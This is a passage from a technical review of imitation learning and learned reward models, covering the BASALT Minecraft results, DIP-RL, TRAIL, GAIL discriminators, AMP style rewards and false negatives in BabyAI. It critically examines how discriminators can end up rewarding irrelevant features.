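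Similar differences exist in recordings from Minecraft. Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues (2023) released almost 14,000 videos of people attempting the four tasks of the BASALT contest in *BEDD*. About 88% of the videos use one compression format and most of the rest use another, probably because the players had different computers. People can't see the difference, but the researchers note that a training algorithm might detect it. An agent's images come straight from the game, so an algorithm could also use compression to tell the recordings from the agent's play, regardless of what the person or the agent was doing.

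The same collection contains some odd demonstrations. In one, a player who was supposed to look for a cave made stone tools instead. In 67 others, the player found a cave but, instead of stopping as instructed, explored it and then left to look for more. Another player built a waterfall, then stared at it for three minutes until time ran out. Such cases make up less than 1% of the data, so they are unlikely to do much damage, but the labelling rule would count each of them as better than anything an agent did.

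### An accurate reward model that didn't help

The automatic labels in Atari were a supplement, but NotYourRL, the team in the 2021 BASALT contest that replaced the human judge with three labelling rules, relied entirely on such labels. Its reward model picked the preferred clip with over 80% accuracy on all four tasks. But according to Shah and colleagues, training on the reward made no visible difference to the agent's behaviour. The team submitted an agent trained by imitation alone, which came third.

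The team tentatively suggests that the winning and losing clips were easy to tell apart but contained too little information about the task. We would expect this from the log-ratio, since the model could reach its accuracy by recognising who was playing.

The accuracy figure is also less impressive than it sounds, because it pools the three rules. If each rule supplied a third of the pairs, a model could be right 83% of the time by always recognising the demonstrations, always telling the agent from the random policy, and guessing which of two clips came later in an episode. Shah and colleagues give no breakdown by rule, so the real model may have been better or worse than chance at judging progress.

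Several other explanations fit the result equally well:

- The tasks were very hard. Even in cave-finding, meant to be the easiest, the best entries succeeded far less often than people do, and no team made much progress on building a house. An agent that almost never finishes a task gets little chance to learn from a reward for finishing, even if the reward is correct.
- The reinforcement learning may have been too weak. The team was short of time, and its agent had to learn from images in a large open world.
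- The reward may have been redundant. The agent was already learning to imitate the demonstrations directly, so a reward for resembling them would have pushed it in a direction it was already going.

Shah and colleagues don't report whether the agent's learned reward rose during training. If it rose while the behaviour stayed the same, the reward model was at fault. If it didn't rise, the agent failed to maximise the reward, and we can learn little from the result about the reward's quality.

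They do suggest that comparisons by real people would probably have made the reward model more useful. The next year's contest offers a rough test of this. KAIROS, a team that had won in 2021 with a different approach, entered an agent that combined imitation with a reward model trained on people's comparisons of videos. Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback*, report an average score of −0.36 for this agent, against −0.32 for the organisers' baseline, which only imitated the demonstrations. The two entries differed in many ways, so the comparison is loose. Still, a similar approach with real human judgements did no better than imitation alone on the same tasks, which makes it harder to attribute NotYourRL's result entirely to its labels.

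Researchers still find that an accurate discriminator doesn't guarantee a competent agent. *TAD* (2026) trains robot policies on a reward computed from a discriminator's output, and notes that the difference between a learned proxy and the intended task matters most when the discriminator's accuracy and success at the task diverge.

### Chopping trees with DIP-RL

DIP-RL had an easier problem, with a fixed starting point, few buttons and only four logs to collect. Novoseller and colleagues compared it with three other methods. One copied the 25 demonstrations without using any reward, and another was SQIL, which has no reward model. The third was soft actor-critic, the reinforcement learning algorithm DIP-RL uses, which received the true reward for each log but had no demonstrations.

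In its best episode, the DIP-RL agent collected all four logs, as the human demonstrators always did. SQIL came close to this maximum, and the other two methods did worse. Averaged over all training episodes, however, SQIL collected 13.8% more logs per episode than DIP-RL. DIP-RL collected about two and a half times as many logs as plain soft actor-critic, and SQIL almost three times as many.

The best episode can make an agent look better than it is. An agent with a 1% chance of collecting all four logs in any given episode has a 63% chance of doing so at least once in a hundred episodes. The average is more informative, but it includes the early part of training, when every agent was still performing poorly. It also comes from a single run of each method, so the 13.8% difference could easily be luck. Novoseller and colleagues acknowledge that DIP-RL's performance was inconsistent between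 episodes and suggest that its changing reward may have made learning unstable.

The advantage over plain soft actor-critic is large, but it doesn't show that the learned reward was better than the true one, because the DIP-RL and SQIL agents also had demonstrations mixed into their training batches. They learned from examples of successful chopping from the first step, while plain soft actor-critic had to chop its first log by accident. Isolating the effect of the learned reward would have required an agent with the same demonstrations in its batches and the true log count as its reward.

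Agents trained with SQIL collected more logs on average than those trained with DIP-RL, even though SQIL has no reward model that could have learned about trees. Its reward only records whether the demonstrator or the agent took each step. An agent can therefore become fairly good at chopping trees from a reward that only identifies the demonstrator, so DIP-RL's log counts can't show that its reward model learned anything more.

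Sikchi and colleagues prove a result that helps to explain this. In their version of the rule, the reward model is trained to output a fixed positive value on the demonstrations and zero on the agent's behaviour. Suppose training settles, so that the policy is close to the best possible under the learned reward and the reward model makes few errors on new data. The agent's performance is then close to the demonstrator's, measured by whatever reward the demonstrator was pursuing, provided that the reward model could have represented that reward. The agent does the task because it has learned to behave like someone who does it. The guarantee covers the agent's behaviour and doesn't require the learned reward to measure success. Under the same conditions, the agent can't do much better than the demonstrator either.

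Novoseller and colleagues conclude that DIP-RL can learn a reward that "reflects human preferences". They had the number of logs but never compared the learned reward with it, so the reward model might have been scoring the act of cutting wood, the jumpiness of the camera, or the view of one particular tree near the starting point. The last is a real possibility because the starting point was fixed, and a reward for reaching that view would be useless in any other forest, however well it worked in that one.

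### Do successful agents also look more human?

Confusing task success with human-like behaviour would matter little if agents that succeed at a task nearly always look human while doing it. The BASALT contests provide some evidence on whether they do, because the organisers asked people about both.

In 2021, judges compared agents on which did the task better and, separately, on which behaved more like a human. KAIROS ranked first in both comparisons. This is weak evidence that doing the task well and behaving like a human go together. KAIROS averaged 0.67, narrowly ahead of the second- and third-placed teams at 0.61 and 0.55, and Shah and colleagues think that repeating the judging might have changed the order. The 2022 organisers add that judges in the 2021 contest called about 80% of comparisons a draw.

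KAIROS also owed its win to a single task. It scored 2.81 at making waterfalls and close to zero on the other three tasks, and both of its nearest rivals did better on each of those three. On human-likeness, Shah and colleagues report only that KAIROS won, so it is unclear whether it looked more human on the tasks it did badly. KAIROS did not use a learned reward. Its agent followed a hand-designed sequence of stages, with some movements learned by imitation and others written by a programmer.

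The judgements in BEDD allow a much better comparison. They come from the 2022 contest and cover 17 players: 13 teams, the imitation baseline, an agent that acted at random, and two human experts. In each of 3,049 comparisons, a judge watched two videos of the same task and answered several questions on one form, always including which player was better overall and which seemed more human-like "rather than a bot or computer player". Anyone can download the answers and count how often judges picked different players for those two questions.

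Milani and colleagues didn't publish that count or a correlation. They plotted six of the players' scores on each question and reported that no agent beat the human experts on any question. Including the humans would therefore exaggerate the link between doing well and looking human, because they score highest on both.

The two answers also influence each other. A judge who has just watched one player succeed and the other fail may call the successful one more human for that reason alone. One judge mixed the two, writing that the losing player "did nothing and still behaved like a bot". The researchers ask what human-like should mean, since a beginner and an expert play very differently. For most tasks, the form also contained factual questions, such as whether the player created a waterfall or entered a cave. A judge's general impression probably affects these answers less, so they would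 measure the task better.

One published case shows that an agent can succeed at a task without doing it in a human manner. GoUp, the winning team in 2022, combined hand-written scripts with networks trained to spot caves, animals and flat ground. Its agent made waterfalls at a rate closer to that of the human players, but did poorly on all the other questions for that task, which covered its movement, choice of location, final picture and resemblance to a human. Some of those failings matter because the instructions asked for a beautiful waterfall and a scenic picture, though they didn't ask the agent to look human. If a reward model had learned from labels that rank every demonstration above every agent, all of GoUp's clips would have been ranked below the demonstrations, including the clips that show a waterfall appearing.

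BEDD could also help test such a reward model directly. A researcher could train one on the demonstrations and an agent's play, then select pairs of videos in which one player made the waterfall and the other looked more human. The higher-scoring video would indicate whether the model had learned the task or the demonstrators' manner.

### Robot tasks with an expert program

More recently, *Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Gao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) reports on agents trained for eight simulated robot-arm tasks, such as sweeping an object and pulling a lever. The agents learned from a fixed set of recorded behaviour and never practised in the simulator. Each reward model had 100 or 200 comparisons with true labels. One baseline added automatically generated pairs that ranked an expert above the general recordings.

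With 100 true labels, the automatic pairs raised the average success rate over the eight tasks from about 45% to 50%. But while success at sweeping rose from 40.4% to 68.0%, success at pulling the lever fell from 98.0% to 66.0%. Results on several tasks varied a lot between the five runs, so the smaller changes mean little. The harm to lever-pulling looks real, because every run without the automatic pairs had come close to 98%, and because success also fell with 200 true labels, from 95.2% to 58.8%.

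Gao and colleagues observe that the version with automatic pairs tended to get worse as the number of true labels rose from 100 to 200, and they suspect that the automatic pairs conflicted with the true ones. Success at sweeping fell from 68.0% to 39.2% with the automatic pairs, but it also fell from 40.4% to 23.2% without them, so the decline may have had another cause.

Conflict better explains the lever result. An agent limited to recorded behaviour could hardly have learned to pull the lever almost every time unless the recordings contained many good attempts. The automatic pairs would have ranked those attempts below the expert's. Human style can't explain the harm, because the expert was a trained program and the recordings came from programs still in training. The harm more likely came from false negatives, which are successful attempts that the rule labels as failures.

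In the method that Gao and colleagues propose, the true labels decide which of two clips is preferred, and the single expert demonstration decides how much each moment of a clip counts, with more weight on moments that resemble something the expert did. The method never labels the expert as better than anything. With 100 true labels, it averaged about 62% and kept lever-pulling at 98.4%. Gao and colleagues compared their method with their own version of a rival, which usually favours the proposed method, but an average gap of 12 points is hard to dismiss.

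*Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (2025) still ranks the human's behaviour above the agent's, but only when the human intervenes. A person watches the agent along with a prediction of where it is heading, and takes over if the prediction looks unsafe. The method assumes that the person's action was better than the agent's, at that moment and in the situations the agent was predicted to reach. It trains the policy on these comparisons without a separate reward model. The person's corrections may still contain habits unrelated to safety, but each comparison now depends on someone's decision that the agent was about to go wrong.

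## Which irrelevant features do adversarial discriminators reward?

Researchers in adversarial imitation have studied more directly what affects a learned reward, by adding irrelevant differences between the demonstrations and the agent's behaviour and then removing them. Their results are relevant to inferred preferences because the ideal discriminator and the ideal reward model depend on the same log-ratio.

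### Two extra blocks on the table

*Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning*, by Konrad Żołna, Scott Reed and colleagues at DeepMind, reports the most thorough of these tests. They trained simulated robot arms to lift, stack and insert small objects. For each task, people recorded 100 demonstrations by steering the arm with a 3D controller. The discriminator judged single moments from camera images and didn't see the arm's commands. Each test attempt lasted 200 steps and earned a point for every step in which the arm had completed the task, for a maximum of 200. The agents never received these points during training.

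On the simplest task, lifting a red block, the team's own method (TRAIL) scored about 155. GAIL scored about 165 with the help of early stopping, which cuts the agent's attempts short so that few of them show success. The team then added a blue and a green block to the table, but the arm still had to lift the red one. TRAIL scored about 180, while GAIL with early stopping fell to about 30. An agent that simply copied the demonstrations did about as well as before, so the extra blocks hadn't made lifting much harder.

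The blocks started in different places each time, so the 100 demonstrations contained 100 layouts, which the discriminator memorised. It could then label every image correctly by whether the layout matched one it had memorised, whatever the arm was doing.

Two further experiments support this explanation. In one, the team started the agent's training attempts from the demonstrations' layouts, so the discriminator could no longer use the layout to tell the agent from the demonstrator. GAIL with early stopping then did much better, even though the test attempts still used new layouts. In the other, people recorded 25 extra demonstrations that the discriminator never trained on. GAIL's discriminator scored the training demonstrations close to 1 and the new ones below 0.5, which means it classed the new ones as agent behaviour. TRAIL's discriminator scored both sets alike throughout training.

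The extra demonstrations also showed people doing the task in the usual human way, so GAIL's discriminator had learned to recognise 100 recordings rather than the task or a general human manner.

### How a feature the agent can't change ruins the reward

The agent can't choose where the blocks start. If the reward is the log-odds, a style feature outside the agent's control in theory adds the same amount to every plan and leaves the best plan unchanged. Żołna and colleagues used GAIL's usual reward, −log(1 − D), which equals log(1 + odds), so that argument doesn't apply to their agent.

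Suppose the odds of "demonstration", judging by the arm and the red block alone, are 1 at a good moment and 0.1 at a bad one, giving rewards of 0.69 and 0.10. Now suppose the layout points to the agent as the source, dividing both odds by a thousand. The odds fall to 0.001 and 0.0001, and the rewards are about the same as the odds. The good moment still earns more, but the gap has shrunk from 0.60 to 0.0009, which training noise can easily obscure.

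With the log-odds as the reward, the gap would be 2.3 in both cases, as long as the discriminator had still learned about the lifting. It may not have, because once the layout predicts every label, the loss is close to zero and further training changes the network very little. This second problem would also affect a reward model trained on inferred preferences, because its updates also shrink when it already ranks every pair correctly.

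### A darker gripper, and a reward for the source alone

Real robots pick up scratches and wear after people have recorded the demonstrations. To imitate this, the team made the gripper a different colour in the agent's attempts than in the demonstrations. GAIL with early stopping became worse at lifting, while TRAIL did better than the demonstrators. When the team combined the new colour with the extra blocks, GAIL learned almost nothing, while TRAIL took longer than before but still succeeded.

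The team also replaced the discriminator with a fixed rule, called an oracle, that gave every demonstration frame a reward of 1 and every agent frame a reward of 0. A discriminator would give the same rewards if it used an irrelevant feature that perfectly separated demonstrations from agent behaviour. The agent trained with the oracle reached roughly half of TRAIL's score on plain lifting and averaged less than 5 points out of 200 with the extra blocks.

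The agent learned something even though all its own frames earned nothing, because its memory also contained the demonstrations. From them it could learn that situations like theirs lead to reward. SQIL uses the same reward, and it did well at chopping trees in Minecraft. The difference between the two lifting results suggests that this was because every Minecraft attempt began in identical surroundings, so what the agent learned from the demonstrator's situations could carry over to its own. When the blocks are scattered, the agent's network can presumably use the layout to distinguish the rewarded situations from its own.

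The Minecraft results are harder to generalise because DIP-RL's agent collected its logs in a setting where a reward for the source alone works unusually well.

### Training the discriminator to ignore the scenery

TRAIL changes only how the discriminator learns:

1. The designer collects two sets of images, one from the demonstrations and one from the agent's attempts, that show the irrelevant differences but no progress on the task. These are the constraining sets. The team used the first 10 frames of each attempt, before the arm had done anything useful.
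2. The discriminator trains on ordinary batches, as in GAIL.
3. At each update, the program also checks the discriminator on images from the constraining sets. If it labels at least half of them correctly, the program reverses the training objective on those images, which pushes the discriminator towards getting them wrong.
4. If it labels fewer than half correctly, the program leaves this extra term out. Otherwise the discriminator would learn to label the images backwards, which also requires using the irrelevant features.

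In symbols, let G be the usual GAIL objective, the sum of log D over demonstration images and log(1 − D) over agent images. When the check in step 3 finds an accuracy of at least one half, the discriminator maximises

G(ordinary images) − G(constraining images)

For example, suppose the discriminator gives an early frame from a demonstration 0.9 and one from the agent 0.2. Then G for this pair is ln 0.9 + ln 0.8, or −0.33, and subtracting it adds 0.33 to the objective. If the discriminator gave both frames 0.5, G would be −1.39, and subtracting it would add 1.39. The discriminator therefore does better by not telling the early frames apart. It still gains from telling demonstrations from agent behaviour in the ordinary images, so it has to rely on what changes later in an attempt, such as whether the red block leaves the table.

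The team also tried constraining sets made by running a random policy in both the demonstrator's and the agent's setup. On the version with the new gripper colour and the extra blocks, these worked about as well as early frames. Early frames are more convenient because they need no new recordings and no access to the original setup. Using 1 to 20 early frames worked well on the two tasks tested, but performance gradually declined beyond 20 frames, or one second of movement. By then, the arm is presumably moving towards the object, and the discriminator is learning to ignore useful behaviour.

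So the designer must know where to find images that contain the irrelevant features without the task, but doesn't need a list of those features. Żołna and colleagues argue that constraining sets that cover only some irrelevant features are still better than none. They acknowledge that suitable sets could be hard or impossible to construct if the irrelevant differences change during an attempt.

This limitation is serious when the irrelevant feature is the demonstrator's manner. People pause, hesitate and move smoothly while doing the task, so the first half-second shows little of this. Data from a random policy shows none of it, because the policy moves the same way in both setups. TRAIL can therefore stop a discriminator from rewarding scenery, but there is no reason to expect it to make the discriminator ignore how a person moves. In these experiments the discriminator saw only single images,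 which limited how much movement it could detect. Early frames would also help little in DIP-RL's Minecraft task, where every attempt starts from the same view.

### Why general regularisation isn't enough

Regularisation limits how complicated a function a network can learn, usually to prevent it from memorising its training data. It doesn't selectively prevent a discriminator from memorising layouts, because the discriminator must locate the red block to judge the lifting, and a network that can locate a red block can also locate a blue one. If an irrelevant clue is simpler than the task, as the colour of a gripper is, a stronger limit could make the network depend on the clue more.

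The team tested one common remedy, image augmentation, which randomly changes the brightness, contrast, cropping and rotation of the discriminator's images. The table gives the best average score in the first 12 hours of training.

| Task | Method | With augmentation | Without augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifting | GAIL with early stopping | 165 | 115 |
| Lifting | TRAIL | 155 | 165 |
| Lifting with extra blocks | GAIL with early stopping | 30 | 5 |
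| Lifting with extra blocks | TRAIL | 180 | 10 |

Augmentation alone didn't solve the problem of the extra blocks, but TRAIL still needed it, probably because the discriminator could otherwise memorise individual images from later in the demonstrations, which the constraining sets don't cover. Spectral normalisation, another regulariser, helped GAIL slightly, but GAIL still failed with the extra blocks.

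One generic change was to give a small discriminator the outputs of a fixed, randomly initialised image network, which makes it harder for the discriminator to pick out particular objects. Combined with early stopping, this was the only alternative to TRAIL that beat simple copying when the extra blocks were present, but it was still clearly worse than TRAIL.

Ovinnikov and Buhmann (2023), in *Regularizing Adversarial Imitation Learning Using Causal Invariance*, tried to make the regularisation distinguish relevant features from irrelevant ones. Their idea comes from image classification, where a network may learn to tell cows from camels by the background. If the photographs come from several places, the animal's shape should predict the label equally well in all of them, while the background's usefulness varies. A classifier that must work equally well everywhere should therefore rely on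 the shape.

To apply this to a discriminator, they multiply its output by a number w, set to 1. If changing w would lower the loss in one setting, the discriminator is overconfident or underconfident there. The penalty for each setting is the square of the gradient of its loss with respect to w, multiplied by a constant that sets the penalty's strength. For example, the gripper's colour might identify demonstrations perfectly in one laboratory and not at all in another. A discriminator that relies on colour would then be underconfident in the first and overconfident in the second, so it would be penalised in both.

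The method assumes that the data come from varied settings, such as several demonstrators or agent behaviour from many stages of training. In a navigation task, the researchers created variety by sending each of ten expert paths through a different intermediate point. They report a consistent benefit, but in their table the penalty gave a better result than no penalty in only 16 of the 32 comparisons, which cover four penalty strengths, two imitation methods and four training schedules.

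The results on simulated walking robots are stronger. Average scores rose in all 16 comparisons with the unregularised versions. For example, a four-legged robot trained with GAIL improved from about 2,160 to 4,290, close to the expert's 4,300. But these tasks had no planted irrelevant feature, so the better scores don't show that the discriminator ignored one. Ovinnikov and Buhmann left images to future work. The penalty also wouldn't stop the discriminator from rewarding a habit that all the human demonstrators share, such as pausing to think or using a mouse, because the habit would identify people equally well in every setting.

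### A reward for lasting longer

Some irrelevant features earn a reward even if the discriminator is untrained. One is the length of an attempt. GAIL's usual reward encourages longer attempts, as in the walking tasks described earlier. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues demonstrated this in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (2018) with Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot whose attempt ends when it falls. They used an untrained discriminator that always output 0.5, so every step earned the same reward of 0.69. Without any demonstrations to learn from, the robot reached about a third of the expert's score and did better than an agent trained to copy the expert.

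The same bias does harm when the agent should finish quickly. Kostrikov and colleagues give an example in which the expert goes from place 1 to place 2 and then to the goal. Another agent goes from 1 to 2, back to 1, and to 2 again before going to the goal.

An ideal discriminator compares how often each move appears among the expert's moves and the agent's. The move from 1 to 2 makes up half of the moves in both, so D is 0.5 and the reward is 0.69. The move to the goal makes up half of the expert's moves and a quarter of the agent's, so D is 2/3 and the reward is 1.10. The expert never goes back, so the discriminator correctly attributes that move to the agent and gives it a reward of 0. The agent still earns more from the detour (0.69 + 0 + 0.69 + 1.10 = 2.48) than from the direct route (0.69 + 1.10 = 1.79).

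Using log D instead has the opposite effect. This reward is always negative, so the agent earns more by ending the attempt early. A log-odds reward can be positive or negative, but early in training the discriminator can easily tell the agent from the demonstrator and gives it mostly negative rewards, so the agent again earns more by stopping early.

Kostrikov and colleagues fix this by adding an extra state to the end of each finished attempt, representing everything that happens afterwards. The discriminator scores this state like any other. If the demonstrators finish while the agent delays, the extra state is more typical of the demonstrations, so reaching it earns a high reward. They tested the fix on a robot arm that had to reach or push blocks, using 600 human demonstrations recorded in virtual reality. The agent learned quickly with their full method but failed completely with the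 usual reward and no extra state.

### Human demonstrators and their habits

Most research on adversarial imitation uses demonstrations made by a trained program, because they are easy to produce in large numbers. Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues trained more than 500,000 agents for *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* and found that relying on these demonstrations can be misleading. On the door-opening and hammering tasks, two of their findings reversed when the demonstrations came from people.

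Showing the discriminator the demonstrator's actions as well as the situations helped on most tasks with machine-made demonstrations, but it hurt with human ones. The researchers suspect timing was the cause. Only the agent's attempts had a fixed length, so it needed to make similar movements at a different speed, which a discriminator that sees actions can penalise. The best reward formula was the log-odds for machine-made demonstrations but GAIL's usual reward for human ones. They suggest that the usual reward works better when the agent can't match the demonstrator exactly, because it corresponds to a measure of distance that limits the penalty for any one mismatch.

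Two tasks are too few for general conclusions, as the researchers acknowledge. Some of the human hammering demonstrations also appear to have failed. But the results suggest that studies with machine-made demonstrations underestimate how much a discriminator picks up from human habits.

Takebayashi, Perantoni and colleagues (2026) isolate the effect of speed in an experiment in *Experience-Based Feasibility-Aware Generative Adversarial Imitation from Observation under Embodiment Mismatch*. A simulated point had to travel 8 metres to a goal, and an attempt ended if the point broke its speed limit. Half of the demonstrations stayed within the limit, and the rest followed nearly the same route too fast. With an ordinary discriminator, the agent reached the goal in 15% of trials. In a second version with five routes, two of them feasible, it succeeded in 50%.

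The researchers then trained a network to reconstruct the agent's own movements, and gave less weight to demonstrated movements that it reconstructed badly, because these looked unlike anything the agent had experienced. Success rose to 90% and 100%. The method assumes that the agent can't perform unfamiliar movements, and raises the weights as the agent gains experience. It would filter out the demonstrator's irrelevant habits only when the agent can't copy them.

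Speed may also have mattered in *KlaskTron-IL* (Sohm, Ramachandran and D'Andrea, 2026). Klask is a table game in which two players move magnetic pegs to knock a ball into the opponent's goal. *KlaskTron-IL* trained a GAIL agent in simulation, then tested its discriminator by changing only the distance between peg and ball in moments from expert play. The discriminator's score always rose as the peg got closer to the ball. Closeness is sensible to reward, but the estimated probability of "expert" moved only from 0.50 to 0.52 across the whole range of distances.

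The agent played badly, drifting passively towards the centre. Sohm and colleagues point out that the expert's commands never exceeded 0.2 metres per second, while the agent's could reach 1.0 and did so on 99.65% of steps. The discriminator might therefore have told the two apart by command size alone, but if it had done so fully, its accuracy should have been far above the reported 55 to 60%. The probe shows that a discriminator's output can rank the values of a relevant feature in exactly the right order and still give the agent very little incentive to act on that feature.

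### Rewarding style on purpose

Computer animators often want a character to move in a particular manner, and they use a discriminator for exactly that. Peng, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *AMP* (adversarial motion priors), give the character a reward with two parts:

reward = 0.5 × task reward + 0.5 × style reward

A programmer writes the task reward, such as a reward for moving in a given direction at a given speed. The style reward comes from a discriminator that compares the character's movements with recorded clips. Its inputs are the speed of the body, the angles and speeds of the joints, and the positions of the hands and feet relative to the body. The researchers deliberately left out task-specific information, such as the location of a target.

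The discriminator learns to output 1 for recorded movements and −1 for the character's own. If its output is d, the style reward is

max(0, 1 − 0.25(d − 1)²)

A discriminator output of 1 gives a style reward of 1, an output of 0 gives 0.75, and an output of −1 gives 0. Keeping the style reward between 0 and 1 prevents it from overwhelming the task reward.

Separating the two rewards shows what each contributes. In one task, the character had to strike a target that might be some distance away. The clips showed people walking or punching, but nobody walking up to a target and punching it. With the task reward, the character learned to combine the two. It could not have learned this from the style reward alone, because the discriminator received no information about the target.

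Rewarding style can also lower task performance. When the character had to move at speeds from 1 to 5 metres per second, it scored 0.90 out of 1 on the task with clips of walking, jogging and running. With only walking clips it scored 0.46, because it kept walking when it should have run. With only running clips it scored 0.63, and it couldn't match the slower speeds. The people in the walking clips didn't run because nobody had asked them to go faster, but the discriminator still penalised the character for running.

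Peng and colleagues also trained characters to imitate single clips using only the style reward. This worked for most movements, including cartwheels and spin-kicks, but for the front flip the character learned to shuffle forwards and avoid falling instead of flipping. When the discriminator wasn't given joint velocities, a character that should have rolled tended to hold a fixed pose on the ground. Both behaviours only partly resembled the clips.

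Robotics has adopted the same division. The survey *Feature-Based vs. GAN-Based Learning from Demonstrations* (Li, Hutter and Krause, 2025) describes such discriminators as well suited to conveying style or guiding movement in general, alongside a task reward. *PhysHSI* (2025), a system for humanoid robots that interact with objects, sums a task reward, a penalty for excessive effort and a discriminator's style reward. *SkillX* (2026), on humanoid soccer, trains a separate discriminator for each skill because a shared one can give ambiguous guidance about style.

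These systems don't prove that a discriminator can only reward style, since their designers leave the task out of its input. *TAD* shows how well an agent can do under that restriction when there is also no task reward to compensate. The agent, a large model that turns images and an instruction into arm movements, had to put an object on a plate. The demonstrations came from a teacher model that succeeded 93.8% of the time. In the main version, the discriminator received only eight joint positions of the arm, with no view of the object or the plate, but the agent's success rate still rose from 26.2% to 76.6%.

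The teacher and the student had the same type of robot arm, so the student could copy the teacher's positions exactly, and an arm that makes the same movements will usually move the object too. The result fits the guarantee that Sikchi and colleagues proved.

Earlier versions had failed. In one, the discriminator also received the student's actions and reached nearly 99.8% accuracy within a few steps, while the student's success rate stayed at 25.4%. It is unclear whether including the actions caused this failure, because the version with only joint positions also stayed at 26.2% until the researchers made the student learn faster. They tested few settings in isolation and didn't repeat the training runs, so the cause of the other early failures is unclear too. A student trained on random rewards reached 42% at its peak during training, so a temporary peak is weak evidence that a reward works.

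The 76.6% counts any attempt in which the object was on the plate at some point. The object was on the plate at the end in only 58.6% of attempts. In one attempt with an earlier version of the student, the arm put the object on the plate, grasped it again and took it away. A discriminator given only the joints can penalise this only if the arm's position looks unlike the teacher's. The teacher's success rate was also lower when measured at the end, at 77.3% instead of 93.8%, so the student may have copied some of these mistakes from the demonstrations.

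## What happens once the agent succeeds as often as the demonstrator?

As an agent gets better at its task, more of its attempts are false negatives, successes that enter the reward model's training data as examples of what to avoid. There are almost none at the start of training, so the reward model can fit most of its labels by recognising success. Once the agent succeeds as often as the demonstrator, success no longer raises the ideal reward, as the worked example showed. To keep lowering its loss, the network must then use something else, such as the demonstrator's habits or details of particular recordings. This can happen even if nobody has planted an obvious clue like a darker gripper.

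*Noise-Guided Transport for Imitation Learning* (2025) defends the labels on the grounds that an agent's behaviour is sub-optimal for the overwhelming majority of its training. That is true, but a sub-optimal agent can still succeed fairly often. If it succeeds half of the time, half of its attempts are already false negatives.

### Removing the agent's successes

Żołna, Saharia and colleagues (2020), in *Combating False Negatives in Adversarial Imitation Learning*, measured the damage in BabyAI, a grid world in which an agent follows written instructions and sees only the 7 by 7 squares in front of it. They used three main tasks:

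- GoToLocal, with instructions such as "go to the yellow key".
- PickupLoc, which describes objects by where they were when the agent started, as in "pick up a box in front of you".
- PutNextLocal, with instructions such as "put the green ball next to the red key".

In the last two tasks, the final view doesn't show whether the agent succeeded, so the team used a recurrent discriminator, a network with memory that processes the instruction and the whole episode. It gave the agent a single reward at the end.

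For each task, the largest set contained as many demonstrations as an agent needed to reach 99% success by copying alone: 125,000 for GoToLocal, 354,000 for PickupLoc and 250,000 for PutNextLocal. The other two sets were 8 and 64 times smaller. So many demonstrations presumably came from a program, in which case human habits played no part.

In a test called oracle filtering, the team then used the game's true success signal to remove the agent's successful episodes from the discriminator's negative examples. The agent still received only the discriminator's reward. The table gives success rates in percent, averaged over three runs.

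| Task | Share of demonstrations | Copying | GAIL | GAIL with oracle filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoToLocal | 1/64 | 67.3 | 52.3 | 99.5 |
| GoToLocal | 1/8 | 90.8 | 86.6 | 99.5 |
| GoToLocal | All | 99.9 | 98.7 | 99.7 |
| PickupLoc | 1/64 | 65.2 | 60.4 | 98.2 |
| PickupLoc | 1/8 | 95.9 | 90.4 | 99.5 |
| PickupLoc | All | 100.0 | 98.2 | 99.5 |
| PutNextLocal | 1/64 | 26.8 | 26.9 | 66.7 |
| PutNextLocal | 1/8 | 77.9 | 80.8 | 93.1 |
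| PutNextLocal | All | 99.9 | 94.9 | 97.4 |

Filtering helped most when demonstrations were scarce. It also helped on a task with only one instruction, "go to the red ball", where it raised success from 78.5% to 99.7% with the smallest set of demonstrations. Success on PutNextLocal stayed below 99% even with filtering and every demonstration, so false negatives weren't the only obstacle.

The log-ratio explains why filtering should work. If no negative example shows a success, the ideal reward for a success has no upper limit, whatever its style. A plain success therefore outranks a stylish failure, unlike with the later agent in the earlier worked example. Among failures, style still raises the reward.

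Filtering is impractical as a remedy because it requires the success signal that a learned reward is supposed to replace. Żołna and colleagues present filtering as a diagnostic tool, and it shows how much knowing which attempts succeeded would help. They didn't examine which features the unfiltered discriminator used, so the results show that false negatives harm the agent, but not that the discriminator had come to rely on the demonstrator's quirks.

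Another of their experiments is relevant to methods that compare short clips. When they trained the ordinary discriminator on unfinished pieces of episodes as well as whole ones, success with the full sets fell from 98.7% to 93.6% on GoToLocal and from 94.9% to 85.0% on PutNextLocal. They suspect that the opening of a demonstration is hard to tell from a failed attempt, and argue that unfinished pieces should count as negatives. DIP-RL's rule instead always counts them as better than the agent's clips.

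### Giving the wrong instruction

Żołna and colleagues also found a way to produce failures without a success signal. Their method, fake conditioning, pairs an episode with a randomly chosen wrong instruction and uses the pair as a negative example. The episode can come from the agent or the demonstrator. For example, an episode in which the agent goes to the yellow key is almost certainly a failure if the instruction was to go to the blue box.

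Both versions have weaknesses. A wrong instruction may mention an object that isn't in the room, so the discriminator can detect the mismatch regardless of what the agent did. If every episode comes from the demonstrator, the discriminator is never trained on the agent's behaviour, so the agent may find ways to exploit its mistakes.

To compensate, the team trained additional discriminators and averaged their rewards with the main discriminator's reward. One detects finished episodes. It learns from complete demonstrations as positive examples and the same demonstrations cut off before the end as negative examples. Another compares the agent's episodes with demonstrations without using the instruction, so it rewards resemblance to the demonstrator on any task. The table gives success rates in percent with the smallest sets of demonstrations.

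| Episodes with a wrong instruction | Additional reward | GoToLocal | PickupLoc | PutNextLocal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's | None | 90.3 | 89.5 | 91.4 |
| Agent's | Finished-episode detector | 98.9 | 96.5 | 98.2 |
| Agent's | Resemblance to demonstrator | 64.2 | 85.3 | 59.4 |
| Demonstrator's | None | 89.0 | 72.5 | 91.0 |
| Demonstrator's | Finished-episode detector | 99.4 | 93.1 | 96.9 |
| Demonstrator's | Resemblance to demonstrator | 94.5 | 88.9 | 37.6 |

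The detector helped in every case, and on PutNextLocal both versions with the detector beat oracle filtering. The reward for resemblance lowered success in four of the six comparisons. Żołna and colleagues attribute this to false negatives, since that reward labels all of the agent's episodes as negative. The risk of exploitation also showed with the full set of demonstrations for PutNextLocal, where the version without any agent episodes reached only 53.1% on its own, well below ordinary GAIL.

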